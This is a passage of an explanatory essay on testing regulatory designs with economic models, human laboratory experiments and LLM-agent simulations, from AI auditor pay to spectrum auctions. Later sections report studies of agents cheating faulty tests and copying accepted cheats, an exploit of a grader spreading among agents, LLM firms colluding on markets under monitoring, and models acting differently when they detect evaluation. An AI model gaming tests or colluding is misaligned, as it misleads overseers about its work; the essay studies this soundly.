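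AI companies can probably learn a lot about an auditor's tools and staff, particularly if they hire the auditor themselves, as in the White House commitment. That favours vigilant pay. It also favours steady spending on detection, because new AI systems keep failing in new ways. Bova and colleagues compare auditors who have stopped improving with the credit rating agencies before the 2007–8 financial crisis, and warn that such auditors give a false impression of safety.

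Vigilant pay requires a government that can find the violations that auditors miss. The model assumes that it always does. Suppose instead that it finds a missed violation with probability *m*. A poor auditor then keeps the payment with probability 1 − *m* and expects *g*(1 − *m*), while a good one still gets *g* − 1. Being good pays only if

*gm* > 1.

This is the condition for deterring a firm with a fine, applied to the auditor. At a payment of 1.2, the government has to find more than 83% of missed violations. If it finds half, the payment has to exceed 2, and if it finds a tenth, the payment has to exceed 10.

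The government's task is easier than the auditor's in one respect, because it can wait for accidents, complaints and leaks to reveal what went wrong. But waiting helps little if a violation the auditor missed leads to a disaster. Auditors who could lose their pay also have a reason to keep quiet about a fault they discover too late, so the government can't rely on them for evidence.

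## Testing a design with human participants

The predictions so far rest on assumptions about what players get from each outcome and how they choose. In a laboratory test, researchers fix the payoffs by paying participants according to the model, then observe how the participants choose.

The economist Vernon Smith explained how to do this with *induced values*. In a market experiment, the researcher gives each buyer a private table of what the researcher will pay for units of a worthless token, say 10 for the first and 7 for the second. A buyer who gets one unit for 6 keeps 4. Because the researcher knows what each token is worth to each person, they can calculate the largest total gain the group could make and the share of it the group achieves. Nobody can calculate that share directly for real firms, which keep their valuations secret. The researcher then does a what-if analysis with people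 instead of a solver, by changing one rule, keeping the tables the same, and running the session again with new groups.

### Talk and fines on a shared resource

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, examined whether people can keep agreements that no outside authority enforces. In each round, eight players each divided tokens between a private investment, which paid 5 cents a token, and a shared resource, which paid less per token as the group put more in. They chose anonymously at computers and then saw the group's total.

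In equilibrium, each player puts 8 tokens into the resource. A group return of 23*X* − *X*²/4 cents, where *X* is the group's total investment and each player's share is proportional to their own, gives exactly that result. After subtracting the 5 cents that each token could have earned elsewhere, the group gains

18*X* − *X*²/4.

The gain is highest at 36 tokens, where it reaches 324 cents. It falls to 128 cents, about 40% of the maximum, at the equilibrium of 64 tokens, and to zero at 72 tokens.

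*Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1998) reports the share of the maximum that groups achieved under different rules. Each player had 10 tokens in one version of the experiment and 25 in another. The researchers tested fines only in the 25-token version, where players could overuse the resource more.

| What players could do | 10 tokens | 25 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 37% | −3% |
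| Talk before every round | Nearly 100% | 62% |
| Fine each other without talking | – | 39% before costs |
| Talk once, then fine each other | – | 85% before costs, 69% after |
| Agree on their own fines | – | 93% |

Talk helped a great deal, and people also paid to fine their neighbours and spent effort drafting rules. The equilibrium prediction, which is about 40% in every row, assumes none of this would happen. In equilibrium, talk makes no difference because promises aren't binding, and nobody pays for fines or works on rules because one person would give up the money or effort while the whole group got the benefit.

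Individual players rarely invested the equilibrium 8 tokens, even though the 37% in the first row appears to support the theory. Many followed a rule of thumb, investing more when the resource had just paid over 5 cents a token and less when it had paid under 5. Investment therefore rose until returns collapsed, then fell, then rose again. When players had 25 tokens instead of 10, the equilibrium was the same but the groups made a small loss. An analyst who had run only the 10-token version might have concluded that the model described how people choose.

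The payoffs help to explain why agreements were harder to keep with 25 tokens. If the players split the most profitable total investment equally, each invests 4.5 tokens and gains 40.5 cents. A player with 10 tokens who cheats by investing them all gains about 76 cents, nearly twice as much. A player with 25 tokens does best by investing about 20, which gains 102.5 cents, two and a half times the gain from keeping the agreement. Players broke their agreements 5% of the time with 10 tokens and 13% of the time with 25.

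When somebody cheated, the others could see only that the total was too high, so they scolded the unknown culprit at the next meeting. A typical complaint was "Some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon." This scolding often worked. The delta parameter of the institutional grammar could represent this, and in the 10-token game, keeping a promise must have been worth about 36 cents a round to those who resisted the temptation. But some of that value may have come from fear that the agreement would collapse, so the experiment doesn't measure guilt or pride separately. According to EconPort, a teaching site for experimental economics, a single discussion raised the yield for only a couple of rounds.

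Fines alone were a poor substitute for communication. Players paid between 5 and 20 cents to fine another player between 10 and 80 cents. They mostly fined people who had overused the resource, but a few fined low investors, whom they suspected of having fined them earlier. The fees and fines wiped out the gains.

Six groups of experienced players could write their own agreement. The 93% in the last row is the average for the four that did, and the two that didn't reached 56%. Groups that can agree on a fine might have cooperated anyway, so the difference may not be entirely due to the fines.

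Other experiments have had mixed results on whether it matters who chooses the rule. Janssen, Goldstone and colleagues (2008), in *Effect of rule choice in dynamic interactive spatial commons*, let some groups vote to divide a resource into private plots and imposed the division on others. They found no significant difference in outcomes. They also describe an experiment by Bischoff in which groups that voted on how often to patrol a fishery earned less than groups with a fixed patrol, perhaps because they voted before they had any experience of the game. There is much stronger evidence for letting people talk than for letting them set their own penalties.

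### A fine without an explanation

In those games each player entered one number per round, so a fined player could guess why. Janssen, Holahan and colleagues (2010), in *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems*, made the task more like fishing. Five people moved around a shared screen collecting tokens worth 2 cents each, and new tokens grew next to those left uncollected. The screen started with 210 tokens. In a four-minute period, a greedy group would collect little more than those 210, while a patient one could collect about 665.

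The experiment used 33 groups. Each played three periods with text chat, punishment or both, and three with neither. Punishing somebody cost one token and took two from them. Groups that began with neither cleared the screen of tokens in about 90 seconds.

Chat raised a group's harvest by about 92 tokens per period, other things equal. Punishment raised it by about 4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. People who lost tokens to a punishment slowed down when their group could chat, but didn't change how they harvested when it couldn't. Janssen and colleagues suggest that, without chat, punished participants couldn't tell whether they had taken too much, moved too fast or harvested in the wrong place.

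Groups that had only talked kept up their harvest after the researchers switched off the chat. Groups that could both talk and punish did worse after losing both options, but only if they had used punishment.

In an ordinary payoff table, a fine with an explanation and a fine without one would be the same rule, because both cost the offender the same amount. The experiment gives a regulator of AI developers a reason to specify what an enforcement notice must contain as well as the size of the fine, particularly because the tests involved are harder to understand than a screen of tokens.

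### Selling the airwaves

The best-known rules to be tested in a laboratory before a government adopted them are those for auctioning radio spectrum in the United States. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) used to award licences after hearings and later by lottery, which drew nearly 400,000 applications for cellular licences. Congress authorised auctions in 1993. At the hearing *FCC Implementation of Spectrum Auctions* (U.S. Congress, 1994), one member said the auctions should raise more than $10 billion over ten years.

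The difficulty was that a phone company may want several neighbouring licences or none. Suppose a firm values a pair at 30 but either one alone at 5. It wins the first for 12, and then a rival pushes the price of the second up to 20. The firm can either stop, having paid 12 for a licence worth 5, or continue and pay 32 for a pair worth 30. A firm that foresees this may not bid at all, even if it values the pair most.

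The economists Paul Milgrom, Robert Wilson and Preston McAfee proposed a *simultaneous ascending auction*. All the licences are on sale at once, and bidding proceeds in rounds until it has stopped on every licence. Firms can switch to another set of licences if one set becomes too expensive. An activity rule takes away bidding rights from firms that wait. The reasons for these features came from theory, but no theorem covered the whole design with many licences that were worth more together than separately.

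Charles Plott of Caltech tested candidate rules in *testbeds*, small working versions of an institution with paid participants. His *Laboratory Experimental Testbeds* (1997) describes their use at three stages. During the rulemaking, experiments compared broad types of auction, and the results favoured selling licences together over selling them one at a time. Experimenters then helped develop the software. Finally, they used what they had learned to help manage the first auctions and interpret the bidding.

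For a planned auction in 2000, Cybernomics' *Plan and Procedures for the Experimental Testing of the FCC Package Bidding* rewarded bidders for exploiting weaknesses in the system and added a bounty for each programming error. The FCC also hired high-school students to try out new software. According to RCR Wireless' *High-school students test auction software*, a student earned $25 for winning a licence below budget and lost $15 for going above it. This was a sensible way to find faults, but a student who won far below budget got the same $25 as one who won just below it, so the prices in the play auction did not indicate what companies would pay.

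The FCC held its first spectrum auction in July 1994, and a larger sale that ended in March 1995 raised about $7 billion. The method worked well enough for other countries to copy it.

Bidders also found loopholes. Some used the last three digits of a bid to name a market where they would retaliate if a rival didn't back off, and in 1997 the FCC announced a $650,000 fine against Mercury PCS for doing this. In a review discussed in Knowledge Problem's *FCC Auction Design*, the experimental economists David Porter and Vernon Smith wrote that signalling and retaliation may have surprised the FCC but "had been observed many times in laboratory experiments". The fault therefore lay more with the rules than with laboratory testing.

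The experimenters could not fix a bigger flaw, the way the licences were divided up, because, as Plott explains, the government had already decided this before the experiments began. In *Measuring the Efficiency of an FCC Spectrum Auction*, Fox and Bajari (2013) studied a 1995–96 sale of 493 small-area licences and estimated that selling four large regional licences instead would have raised the efficiency of the outcome by 48%. A test that takes the licence map as given can identify the best auction rules for that map even when a different map would produce a better outcome.

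One remedy for the pair problem is a *package bid*, an offer for several licences that wins all of them or none. Experiments for the FCC (2007) compared an auction without packages, one in which bidders made up their own packages, and one with a fixed hierarchy of packages. The auction with bidders' own packages took 20% more rounds than the one with the hierarchy, because overlapping packages are hard to coordinate. The FCC used a hierarchy for part of its 2008 auction.

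### The dispute over credit

The Technology Policy Institute's *Beauty Contests to Auctions* (2024) quotes a common version of the story, in which Evan Kwerel of the FCC conceived and implemented the auctions based on Milgrom and Wilson's theories. Philosophers and historians of economics have questioned this version. Guala (2001), in *Building economic machines*, treats the auctions as engineering that required designers to combine models with experiments. Alexandrova and Northcott, in *Progress in Economics*, point out that microeconomic models are highly idealised and predict poorly, so a successful auction is not simply a case of a model predicting correctly. On their account, designers used models to find features to try, and needed experiments to establish that the features worked together.

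In *A tale of two auctions* (2008), Edward Nik-Khah calls the participants' own histories boastful and says they leave out a great deal, above all the part that telephone companies played in shaping the rules. He had criticised the usual accounts in a 2006 article, to which Guala replied in *Getting the FCC auctions straight*. Plott, a participant, partly agrees about the companies' role. Companies knew that the rules would affect who won and at what price, and they hired consultants to promote rival designs out of "self-interest and fear".

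Nobody ran the 1994 sale under a rival set of rules, so we can't measure how much each group contributed. But the companies' role matters to anyone who wants to repeat the exercise, because a firm that pays for an experiment can choose market conditions in which its preferred rule does well, without misreporting any numbers. Publishing the test conditions and letting opponents add their own would help. The problem continues after a design is adopted. ProMarket's *It Is Such a Small World* (2020) reports Glen Weyl's complaint that private equity firms profited from the design of the 2017 spectrum auction with help from colleagues of its designers.

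### A winner that couldn't pay

The 1995–96 C block sale of small-area licences used the simultaneous format that had already worked. Congress wanted small businesses to take part, so the FCC reserved the block for them and let them pay 10% of their bids up front and the rest over ten years. Bids reached about $10 billion. NextWave, the largest winner, went bankrupt before it had paid for its licences. Silicon Flatirons (2018) recounts almost ten years of litigation, in which the Supreme Court held that bankruptcy law protected the company's licences. NextWave returned some of them in a settlement and sold others to Verizon for $3 billion.

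A small calculation shows what the payment terms did. Suppose a licence will turn out to be worth either 150 or 50 to a firm, with equal probability. A firm that must pay in full bids at most 100. A firm that pays a tenth of its bid *b* now can walk away if the licence is worth only 50, so it expects

−0.1*b* + 0.5(150 − 0.9*b*) = 75 − 0.55*b*,

and can afford to bid up to 136. If the two possible values are 190 and 10, the average is still 100 but the firm can bid up to 173. A cautious firm that is sure of earning 110 from the licence loses to both. The loan therefore attracts high bids and also selects the firms most likely to default.

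The tests of the bidding rules included nothing like this, because laboratory participants settle up at the end of the session and can't go bankrupt three years later while still holding the token. Analysts treated the auction as a way to find the highest bidder and wrongly assumed that this bidder would pay.

A design that works in one country can also fail in another. Britain's 2000 auction of mobile licences, which Paul Klemperer designed with Ken Binmore, raised about €650 per person. The Netherlands used a similar ascending format a few months later and raised about €170. Britain had five licences and four established operators, so at least one licence had to go to a newcomer. The Netherlands had five licences and five established operators, so newcomers had little reason to bid. Klemperer (2002) concludes that the most important task in auction design is to prevent collusion, predatory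 behaviour and the deterrence of entrants. A laboratory experiment that recruits a fixed number of bidders and pays them to attend cannot test whether bidders would choose to enter.

### Planning a test of an AI audit rule

A laboratory experiment would be a good way to compare a bounty with vigilant pay for AI auditors. Some participants would play auditors and others companies, with payoffs taken from Bova and colleagues' model. Half the groups would use the bounty and half vigilant pay. The experiment would test the model's prediction that, when companies respond to the threat of detection, auditors invest in detection tools only under vigilant pay. Auditors would need some starting money because a good auditor can lose money under the bounty.

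Players in the same group influence one another, so each group counts as one observation, however many people are in it. Five groups under each rule could still be enough to detect a large effect. If the rule made no difference, the chance that every vigilant-pay group would invest more than every bounty group would be 1 in 252.

Such a test could also check things the model leaves out. The researcher could privately tell an auditor about a fault they missed and see whether they report it, even though reporting it means losing the payment. Another version could let auditors and companies chat and make side payments, with a reward for anyone who finds a way to keep the money without doing the work. If participants can't explain afterwards what would have made them lose their pay, the rule probably needs rewriting before anyone tests it on professionals.

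The results would be less reliable for predicting how many real auditors would cheat. A student with $20 at stake for two hours has no career to protect and no large client to lose. Professional auditors have habits and standards that students don't, which could make them more honest or only better at producing paperwork. Janssen and colleagues note that experiments with Colombian villagers reproduced the main findings from American students, but that results across several field settings varied more than in the student samples and depended on local conditions. Recruiting working auditors would therefore be worth the expense for the question about late reporting, but not for finding bugs in the software.

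Participants in a laboratory experiment, even professionals, have to accept the rules they are given. A real AI company could lobby for a narrower definition of "unsafe" after its first bad report, but researchers can study such lobbying only if they include it as a move in the game.

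## Testing a design with AI agents as the players

A laboratory session needs a room, a budget and human participants. With large language models (LLMs) as the players, a researcher can run the same game thousands of times on a computer. An *LLM agent* is a language model with a prompt that gives it a role. In some studies, it also has memory or tools.

Researchers use AI agents as players for two purposes. Some use them as a cheap substitute for people or firms, and their results are reliable only to the extent that the agents act like those they replace. Others want to test rules for AI agents themselves, such as programs that set prices or write software. Those agents need not resemble people or firms, as long as they behave in the test as they would in real use.

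### Agents in place of regulators, developers and users

Buscemi and colleagues had GPT-4o and Mistral Large play Alalawi and colleagues' game between users, developers and regulators. All three players in a game ran on the same language model and couldn't communicate. The table shows the most common outcomes when they played the game once, next to the evolutionary model's predictions. Cheap enforcement reduces the regulator's payoff by 0.5, and costly enforcement reduces it by 5.

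| | Evolutionary model | GPT-4o | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators' records secret, enforcement costly | Users adopt, nobody complies or enforces | Users mostly refuse | All three cooperate |
| Records public, enforcement cheap | All three cooperate | All three cooperate | Nobody cooperates |
| Records public, enforcement costly | Nobody cooperates | Mostly cooperation | Nobody cooperates |

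In the middle row, the two models gave opposite answers, each matching one of the game's two equilibria. The bottom row is harder to defend as strategy, because GPT-4o's regulators tended to enforce even though a regulator loses by enforcing there. Buscemi and colleagues hypothesize that training data about real regulators and companies influenced the models' choices.

In ten-round games, the developers and regulators played by GPT-4o started out cooperative and became less so, while cooperation between those played by Mistral dipped and then recovered. Adding a sentence about one player's personality, for example that the regulator was strict, also made GPT-4o more pessimistic. In most of those games nobody cooperated, although the records were public and enforcement was cheap. A legislature using these results to decide whether to publish regulators' records would have learned mainly that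 the answer depends on the model and the prompt.

*Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) added journalists as a fourth player. If journalists investigate developers thoroughly, users can avoid unsafe products on their own, and the regulator saves money by not enforcing the rules. The agents again ran on GPT-4o and Mistral Large, so the study doesn't test whether newer models behave differently.

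### Newer models, and people

No one seems to have repeated the three-party game on current models, but some of the same researchers have tested newer models in other games. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had six copies of a model play a game in which each player starts with 40 units and can put 0, 2 or 4 into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's remaining units with probability *p*.

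Meeting the target costs each player 20 and leaves 20. Paying nothing leaves 40(1 − *p*) on average. The group should therefore pay nothing when *p* is below one half and 20 each when *p* is above one half. The table shows what the models paid. The first column uses the ordinary prompt, and the other columns use a plainer prompt that told players to care only about their own cash.

| Average payment per player | No risk, ordinary prompt | No risk, cash only | 10% risk, cash only | 90% risk, cash only |
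|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the group | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Under the ordinary prompt, four of the five models paid about 20 to prevent a catastrophe at every positive risk, from 10% to 100%, and the fifth, Grok, paid far more. When the risk was zero, GPT-5.6 Luna paid nothing, but the other four models still paid. Human groups in the original experiment did respond to the level of risk, meeting the target in half of their games at 90% risk and in none at 10%.

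This matters for anyone testing a penalty, because a subject that pays 20 whatever the risk will make every change in the risk look irrelevant. Researchers can't rule this out with comprehension questions. When asked which plan paid more, Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk changed, but they kept paying the same amount.

Other failures do come from misunderstanding. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) used the AI race in which two developers who always act safely each expect a payoff of 59, and tested whether the models could follow the game before interpreting their behaviour. Models could recall the rules well but still be poor at working out the current state of the race or the expected payoffs. In a repeated game such errors accumulate, because each mistaken move changes the position everyone plays from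 next.

The best evidence for stand-ins is in Manning and Horton's *General Social Agents* (2025). They started with a game in which players ask for between 11 and 20 and earn a bonus for asking for exactly one less than their opponent. A player who thinks one step ahead asks for 19, one who expects that asks for 18, and so on. They wrote prompts that told agents to reason to different depths, then chose the mixture of prompts that best matched a sample of fewer than 200 human choices. Months later, they generated 883,320 new games, drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people each play one.

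On average, the tuned agents assigned 1.54 times as much probability to people's actual choices as untuned agents did, and 1.38 times as much as a Nash equilibrium did. The tuned agents ran on GPT-4o, so a good method can get useful forecasts from an old model. Their prompts worked in new games because they described a way of reasoning. Manning and Horton contrast this with an instruction to offer between $6 and $9, which might fit human behaviour perfectly when people divide $20 but makes no sense when they divide $5.

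Their result covers people's first move in an unfamiliar game, not their behaviour in the tenth season on a canal, when farmers have learned who cheats. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compares agents with people in a repeated dilemma on a network, and finds that agents can match the group's level of cooperation without matching the spread of individual behaviour. The same 10% violation rate could mean that every firm breaks the rule one time in ten, or that one firm in ten always breaks it. Occasional inspections and a modest fine may be enough in the first case, while the second needs a way to find and remove the persistent offenders.

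*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reviews other studies in which agents behave like people on average, though some are more generous than people, and more capable models tend to behave more uniformly. A more capable model therefore isn't necessarily a better stand-in for people. For now, agents tuned on human data from similar games can give a reasonable rough forecast of how people will first respond to a new rule, but they are a poor basis for estimating how many firms will still comply after five years.

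### Sanctions for agents that divide a market

When a rule is meant to govern AI agents, the agents used to test it don't need to resemble people. Anthropic expects that agents may come to deal with one another more than with people, while existing institutions assume that overseers working at human speed can keep up. This could cause trouble in pricing, for example, where agents may learn to stop competing without anyone telling them to.

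*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) simulated markets with two firms and two goods. In each round, the firms chose how much of each good to make, and prices fell as total output rose. In the study it was replicating, the price of each good was 100 minus half the total output, and each firm could make one good for 40 a unit and the other for 50, which shows why the firms might collude.

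If the firms compete, each makes a profit of about 1,444 per round at a price of 63.3, according to a hand calculation. If each makes only the good that costs it less, both earn 1,800 and customers pay 70. The firms can divide the market this way without exchanging messages, since each can see what the other produces.

The experiment compared three regimes. The first had no rule. The second put a written ban on collusion in each firm's prompt. In the institutional grammar, this ban was a norm because breaking it had no consequences. The third regime added consequences, or an "or else", through a *governance graph*, a public file that lists the states a firm can be in and the permitted moves between them.

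| State | How a firm gets there | Consequence | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Starts here | None | – |
| Warning | Evidence of collusion | A public notice | Expires |
| Fined | Further evidence | 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, at least $200 | Better conduct, or a credit |
| Credited | Spends a credit earned by two rounds of recovery | A lower fine | Returns to Active |
| Suspended | Persistent coordination | No production for a fixed period | Expires |

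One program, the Oracle, checked public market data for signs of collusion. Another, the Controller, moved firms between states, making only the moves listed in the file, and kept a permanent log. Neither program changed a firm's output decisions. Every round, each firm received a notice of its status, what the institution was monitoring and how to recover.

To deter collusion, the expected penalty must again exceed the gain. With the profits above, the gain is 356 a round. The lowest fine is 630, so it deters a firm that expects to pay it more than 56% of the time. For the 100% fine, the threshold is only about 20%.

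Severe collusion occurred in 50% of the 90 runs with no rule, 44.4% of the 90 with the written ban and 5.6% of the 90 with the governance graph. The ban's effect varied by model. Grok-4 Fast colluded less under it, but GPT-5 Mini colluded more. The graph reduced collusion in all six set-ups, three with copies of one model and three with mixed pairs. If the graph made no difference, the chance of all six moving in the same direction would be 2 in 64, or about 3%. This is a better guide to the strength of the evidence than the number of runs, because runs with the same models and prompts resemble one another.

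Sanctions were common despite the deterrence. The Controller issued 427 fines and 303 warnings, and 81 of the 90 runs had at least one sanction. The comparison can't separate the effect of the fines from that of the notices, because firms under the written ban received no feedback on their own conduct. In the token-collecting experiment with human groups, penalties without an explanation had almost no effect, so a version with notices but no fines would be worth running.

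The more serious weakness is how the study measures success. It scores collusion by how far each firm specialises and how much one firm dominates each good, and the Oracle monitors the same two things. Suppose each firm instead makes 30 of each good. The price is 70, the same as when they divide the market, and each firm earns 1,500, which is still more than it would earn by competing. The study would score this as no evidence of collusion, because neither firm specialises or dominates. The Oracle might notice if the firms' output stayed nearly identical for several rounds, but the headline figures would not show it. Average profits fell by 16% under the graph, which could reflect more competition or just the fines. Prices would have been a better test, because the Oracle doesn't police them and customers pay them.

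### Agents that write their own laws

Researchers wrote the rules in that experiment, but Rehm let the agents write them in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026). Five agents share a lake for 12 rounds, and each needs 7 fish a round. The fish they leave double, up to the lake's capacity. An agent that runs short and has no savings is permanently out of the game.

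After each catch, the agents talk and may propose laws written as short Python programs. Software tests each proposal and shows the voters a preview of its effects. A law that wins a majority runs automatically in every later round. Laws can limit catches, impose penalties, move savings or expel a member. In the comparison groups, agents can talk but can't make laws.

Rehm tested eight models with five runs each, so each success rate below is out of 40 runs. A run succeeds if the community reaches the end without anyone starving, even if it has expelled someone.

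| Lake | Sustainable catch at the end | Five agents need | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Tight | 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too small | 28 | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

Laws seem to help when there are enough fish for everyone, but they hardly help when the lake is too small. The evidence for the benefit is weaker than the 22.5-point gap suggests, because the *p*-value rises from 0.035 to 0.211 after correcting for the study's six comparisons.

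The smallest lake could still feed four agents, since 4 × 7 = 28. The agents saw this and often proposed to expel members, but then voted the proposals down. Across all three lakes, 16.9% of proposals had a preview that named someone to expel, and only 1.6% of those passed. Giving the community a treasury of 100 fish raised success on the smallest lake to 27.5%, almost always with all five members still present. At the final capacity the community is 7 fish short each round, so the treasury could cover 14 such rounds, which is longer than the whole game. But the agents still had to pass a law to share out the fish, and most communities failed. Extended reasoning before proposals and votes also raised success to 27.5%, but all the communities that succeeded this way had lost members.

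Rehm then took a law from one of the runs and edited it to expel a member either at once or in a later round. It passed 8.3% of the time when it expelled someone at once and the preview named them, and 54.7% when it expelled someone later and the preview showed no victim. Two-thirds of the voters who saw the standard summary of the delayed version mentioned the removal when they explained their vote, so most of them had noticed it. When voters saw the full program, they approved both versions less often, but they still approved the delayed one more often than the immediate one. When the ballot for the delayed version also named the future victim, approval fell to 32.6%.

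A game tree built only from the delayed law would be the same whether or not that name appeared on the ballot. Anyone designing a voting procedure for agents therefore has to test the ballot as well as the voting rule. For example, the designer could require the software to simulate every proposal and name each member the proposal would expel under foreseeable conditions. Rehm's results suggest that this would block more expulsions, including ones the community needs in order to survive.

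### Old constitutions for new teams

Agents can also work under institutions that people have already tried. In *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow*, Fei, Guo and Xiao (2026) turned seven historical governments into ways of organising a team of agents. In the version based on Tang dynasty China, one agent drafts a plan, another can send it back for revision, and six "ministries" carry it out. In the Athenian version, seven citizens vote. Teams running on three different models then did office tasks such as drafting emails and handling files.

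The gap between the best and worst institutions was 57 to 61 percentage points on 23 tasks, but no institution was best for every model. The Tang design scored 88.2% with MiniMax M2.5 and 21.6% with Kimi K2.5. With Kimi, the reviewer kept rejecting plans, and in 18 of the 23 tasks the team used up its 32 steps before getting approval. On a harder set of 104 tasks, the gap shrank to 8 to 12 points and the rankings changed again.

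The version based on the US federal government had five reviewers, any of whom could end the task by rejecting the work. If each reviewer independently rejects good work 10% of the time, only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of it passes all five. This simple model may explain part of that version's poor scores. It also applies to AI oversight, where each extra reviewer can catch a dangerous release but also block a safe one.

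Fei and colleagues ran each combination of model, institution and task set only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The institutions also came with different role descriptions, so it is hard to attribute the results to structure alone. Finally, the agents all had the same goal, so the study tests how to organise a willing team, whereas most AI governance rules have to work on companies that would rather not comply.

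### Cheating that spreads

Most of the games so far assume that players decide by comparing payoffs, regardless of what they have heard about other players' tricks. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, shows that this assumption can fail badly with AI agents.

Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one of the automatic tests was wrong, so that correct code failed it. The instructions forbade code written to fool the tests and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. When agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of past work, 94% cheated when the record listed a teammate's cheat as accepted, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

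A rough calculation shows what this does to a forecast. Take ten agents who each cheat 7% of the time when alone. If they were independent, the violation rate would stay at about 7%. But the chance that at least one of the ten cheats is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or 52%. If the tests accept that cheat and everyone sees it, the average rate in the next round is about

0.52 × 94% + 0.48 × 4% ≈ 50%.

Few teams would be near that average, because almost everyone would cheat in about half of them and almost nobody would in the other half.

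Players in evolutionary models copy successful strategies, but Vaid's agents also copied cheats that had failed. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated themselves. A note that an audit had reversed an acceptance and penalised the cheat reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. The record may work partly as instructions, since it contains code that passes a test honest code can't. If so, a public register of violations could teach people how to commit them, even if it also reports the punishments. Vaid didn't test whether removing rejected cheats from the record would reduce copying.

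The effect of a warning depended heavily on its timing. After an honest agent sent a message about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabelled in the record, compared with 82% if it was already recorded as accepted. An auditor who reports a problem a week after the regulator has approved the practice may be much less useful than one who reports it the day before the approval.

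On the first problem, in networks of 256 agents where each could see the work of six neighbours, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the second, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so cheating doesn't always spread. Some models also behave differently. In all 84 cases where Claude Opus 5.5 saw that a cheat had been accepted, it reported the faulty test.

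Cheats also spread among agents outside experiments designed to make that happen. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind simulation in which 100 agents worked together on 71 mathematical problems. They had solved 37 correctly when one agent found a way to exploit a flaw in the automatic grader. Within 27 minutes the exploit had spread through their shared library, and the group had got the other 34 marked as solved. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* is more cautious about cases in which agents found one another's exploits on a message board. Agents that went looking for the board were probably already trying to cheat, so these cases don't show how much the messages changed their behaviour. Vaid's experiments avoid that problem by controlling which agents see the cheat.

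### How far to trust the results

Prompt wording is the most obvious threat to all these studies. On Rehm's smallest lake, agents voted for their own expulsion 34% of the time with the basic prompt, 91% with an added sentence about duty to the community, and 2.5% with one about self-interest. The owners of real agents will write their own prompts, so an analyst can't remove this sensitivity by finding the correct one. It makes more sense to run the test with several plausible prompts, including one that tells agents to be ruthless, and report the range of results.

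A test with many agents can still cover very few models. Of Vaid's 20,111 agents, 16,129 ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, so they show precisely how that model behaves but reveal little about its competitors. Tests with copies of one model can also miss how different models behave together. In Huynh and colleagues' game, six copies of Gemini always met the target. When a copy of Qwen, which tended to stop paying in the last round, took one of the six places, the group met it in only 11 of 30 games.

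The game may also have been described in a model's training data. Buscemi and colleagues argued that their game was too unusual for this, but that argument is weaker for models trained after the study became public. Manning and Horton's approach of generating new games is safer. A quicker way to check for recall is to keep the familiar story and change the payoffs so that the well-known answer is wrong.

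Agents that recognise a test are harder to deal with. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite evidence that models can behave differently when they infer that they are being evaluated. Huynh and colleagues' ordinary prompt called the game a collective-risk social dilemma, although removing the name and the moral language changed most models' payments very little. Vaid's tasks look more like ordinary work, but they come from a published set of problems with deliberately faulty tests. A model that had learned to spot such problems could achieve Claude's perfect record without being as honest elsewhere. One way to check is to compare a model's behaviour in the test with logs from its real deployments.

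Even a sound result may not hold when the models change. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that cooperation differs between providers and between generations of models. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) found OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini the most cooperative of four models, whereas an earlier study ranked OpenAI's GPT-4o below its rivals from Anthropic and Google. The two studies used different games, which may explain part of the reversal.

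A regulator who tests a rule on this year's agents therefore needs to rerun the test when companies upgrade them. The companies may have some control over the result. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026) models a regulator who sets the rules for a market in which people delegate their bargaining to language models. Each new language model adds a strategy the regulator didn't choose, and the paper argues that releasing them one after another makes such a market easier to manipulate.

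## What the models leave out of social life

A what-if analysis changes a rule and assumes the players stay the same. Critics in sociology, law, philosophy and economics object that a new rule can change the players too. The best-known evidence for this is that some fines have made an offence more common. The critics also object that the analyst's choice of what to hold fixed is never neutral.

### Late parents

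In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa that closed at four in the afternoon. When parents came late, a teacher had to wait with the child. After counting late arrivals for four weeks, the researchers had six randomly chosen centres announce a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70, for each child collected more than ten minutes late. The fine ended after twelve weeks, and the other four centres never had one.

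| Late pick-ups per centre per week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 (fine) | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

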